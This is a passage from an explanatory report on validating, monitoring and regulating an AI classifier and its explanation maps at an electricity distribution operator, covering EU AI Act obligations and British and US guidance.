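| Retest | After retraining, a change of meter or firmware, or a major change to the network; otherwise every year |
| Responsible person | The head of fault analysis, who can suspend the system |

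The DSO can run the replacement check on every event, because two extra runs take far less time than the occlusion map. When the software withholds a map, the screen should show why. Otherwise, analysts may assume the map is late and accept the label while they wait.

### Why the same classifier fails for live switching

A dispatcher needs to know whether a feeder is safe to reconnect. Neither the classifier nor any explanation method can show this, even if every label is right and every map is faithful, because the recordings come from the busbar, where the voltage recovers whether or not the fault has cleared.

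Suppose the DSO bought a different model with measurements from the feeder itself, and wanted at most one in 1,000 of its "safe to reconnect" outputs to be wrong. If a test of $n$ outputs contains no errors, the true error rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The DSO would therefore need about

$$n=\frac{3}{0.001}=3{,}000$$

outputs without a single error. At 80 faults a year, collecting them would take more than 37 years. Several DSOs could pool their records, and simulated faults could expose some errors, but for the foreseeable future a DSO will have much better evidence for its cable tests and relays than for such a model.

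A system that supports live decisions would need to give an earlier warning than one used for review. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal in which an AI assistant alerts the control room in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that people are not suddenly left with the problem. Withholding an explanation from a dispatcher who has four minutes is useful only if the notice arrives in time to use the fallback.

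### Monitoring after deployment

Leyli-abadi and colleagues list continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour as one of the basic functions of their framework for critical infrastructure. For the hypothetical classifier, an analyst could judge the recordings behind 50 random sag labels each month without seeing the labels or maps. At the accepted error rate of 6%, an average of three labels would be wrong each month. The DSO might suspend the classifier if eight or more are wrong. If the classifier had not changed, this would happen by chance in about 1% of months. If the share of correct labels fell to 80%, the DSO would have about an 81% chance of detecting the drop in the first month.

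The DSO should also track the share of maps that the replacement check rejects. In the acceptance test, it rejected 14% of the sag maps. If that share rose to 40% while the labels stayed right, the classifier might have started to rely on something new, such as noise from a recently installed meter. The rise could warn the DSO before the labels go wrong. The average physical agreement score is unsuitable for monitoring, because it barely fell when noise ruined the labels in the test by Chen and colleagues.

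When the DSO changes its meters, it can install old and new ones side by side at a few substations for a month or two. Both record the same events, so any difference in the labels must come from the meters. After retraining the model, the DSO should run a fixed set of past events through the old and new versions and compare the labels and the maps. It should tell analysts if the maps have changed, even if accuracy has improved.

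The DSO can also use the log to check how analysts work with the system. If analysts accepted nearly all the wrong labels that came with a map but rejected many of those without one, the maps are probably causing over-reliance. This is weaker evidence than a trial would give, because the software withholds maps from some kinds of events more often than others.

### When EU law treats a grid model as high-risk

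The permitted decision also affects the DSO's legal position. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A system used solely to make a service more efficient or convenient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

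The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are a non-binding interpretation of the high-risk category. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft treats an infrastructure system as high-risk only if the company using it is a designated "critical entity" under EU resilience law. The same classifier could therefore be high-risk at one DSO but not at another.

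The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are difficult to reconcile. The page lists a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that staff can switch loads, and one that detects anomalies for a person to check, where the output might inform later improvements. The hypothetical classifier fits this last example as long as analysts use it only to review past events. If dispatchers used it for switching, it would look more like the high-risk example.

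The Commission is right that a false outage warning does not itself cause an outage, but it overlooks that staff who switch loads because of the warning can overload a healthy feeder, as in the case of the loose meter connection. It also argues that the system is only one precaution among several. The exemption is easier to defend if the other precautions, such as relays and switching procedures, work independently of the model.

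Planners face a similar uncertainty. The examples exempt predictive maintenance for gas pipelines where existing safety systems remain independent. But McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions in the draft includes detecting maintenance needs that, if unaddressed, could directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity. A model that predicts failing cable joints could arguably fit either description. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

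The duties for this category apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the exemption also covers units sold later, provided the model is unchanged and at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline. A DSO that buys a classifier in 2028 therefore cannot assume that it meets the new requirements. The exemption does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change.

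A DSO could also take on a supplier's duties by accident. If it buys a tool for event review and changes its purpose to live switching, the DSO may count as the provider of a new high-risk system under the Act. The original supplier must help with documentation and testing unless it clearly specified that the tool must not be turned into a high-risk system. This is another reason to list the prohibited decisions in the acceptance record.

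### What the Act requires of explanations

*Article 13*, as currently worded on the European Commission's page, requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy the supplier measured and any known circumstances that could affect it. "Where applicable", they must also describe what the system can provide to explain its output. Article 13 does not name an explanation method or require a test of faithfulness. A supplier could apparently comply by reporting the classifier's accuracy and describing its occlusion maps, without checking whether the maps reflect what the classifier used.

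The rules on human oversight are more demanding. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. A convincing but false map makes correct interpretation harder, so there is a good case that suppliers should test any maps they provide. But Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and sets no pass mark.

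It also requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. This rule does not apply to electricity, but a DSO could adopt the idea by having a second dispatcher check the independent evidence before anyone closes a breaker. The second dispatcher should not see the map, because it could mislead both of them.

Electricity customers cannot use the Act's right to an explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected them, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page excludes critical-infrastructure systems. A customer who loses supply after a dispatcher follows a wrong prediction would need to rely on other law. The exclusion does not affect the duties to operators under Articles 13 and 14.

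Regardless of the risk category, suppliers and companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level. In training, a DSO could show analysts a faithful map and a convincing but false one for the same recording.

Even if its classifier is not high-risk, the DSO can demand the Article 13 information in its tender and add the faithfulness tests the Act leaves out. McCann FitzGerald notes that a critical entity can require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents without revealing its designation to the supplier. The Commission must publish guidance on suppliers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, but DSOs writing acceptance records now will have to design their own monitoring.

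### Official advice in Great Britain and North America

Ofgem's AI guidance is closer to operators' daily work. It advises fitting explanations to their audience and letting users escalate outputs that look wrong or opaque. Both are sensible, but a false explanation can still suit its audience, and users are unlikely to escalate an output that looks right. A British DSO would therefore need to add its own test of whether explanations are faithful to the model.

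In North America, NERC sets mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, which under US law excludes facilities used in local distribution. Its papers on AI in system operations are advisory. A US distribution company therefore cannot rely on NERC's standards to decide whether an explanation is good enough for its dispatchers. It would have to set its own pass marks or agree on them with its state regulator.
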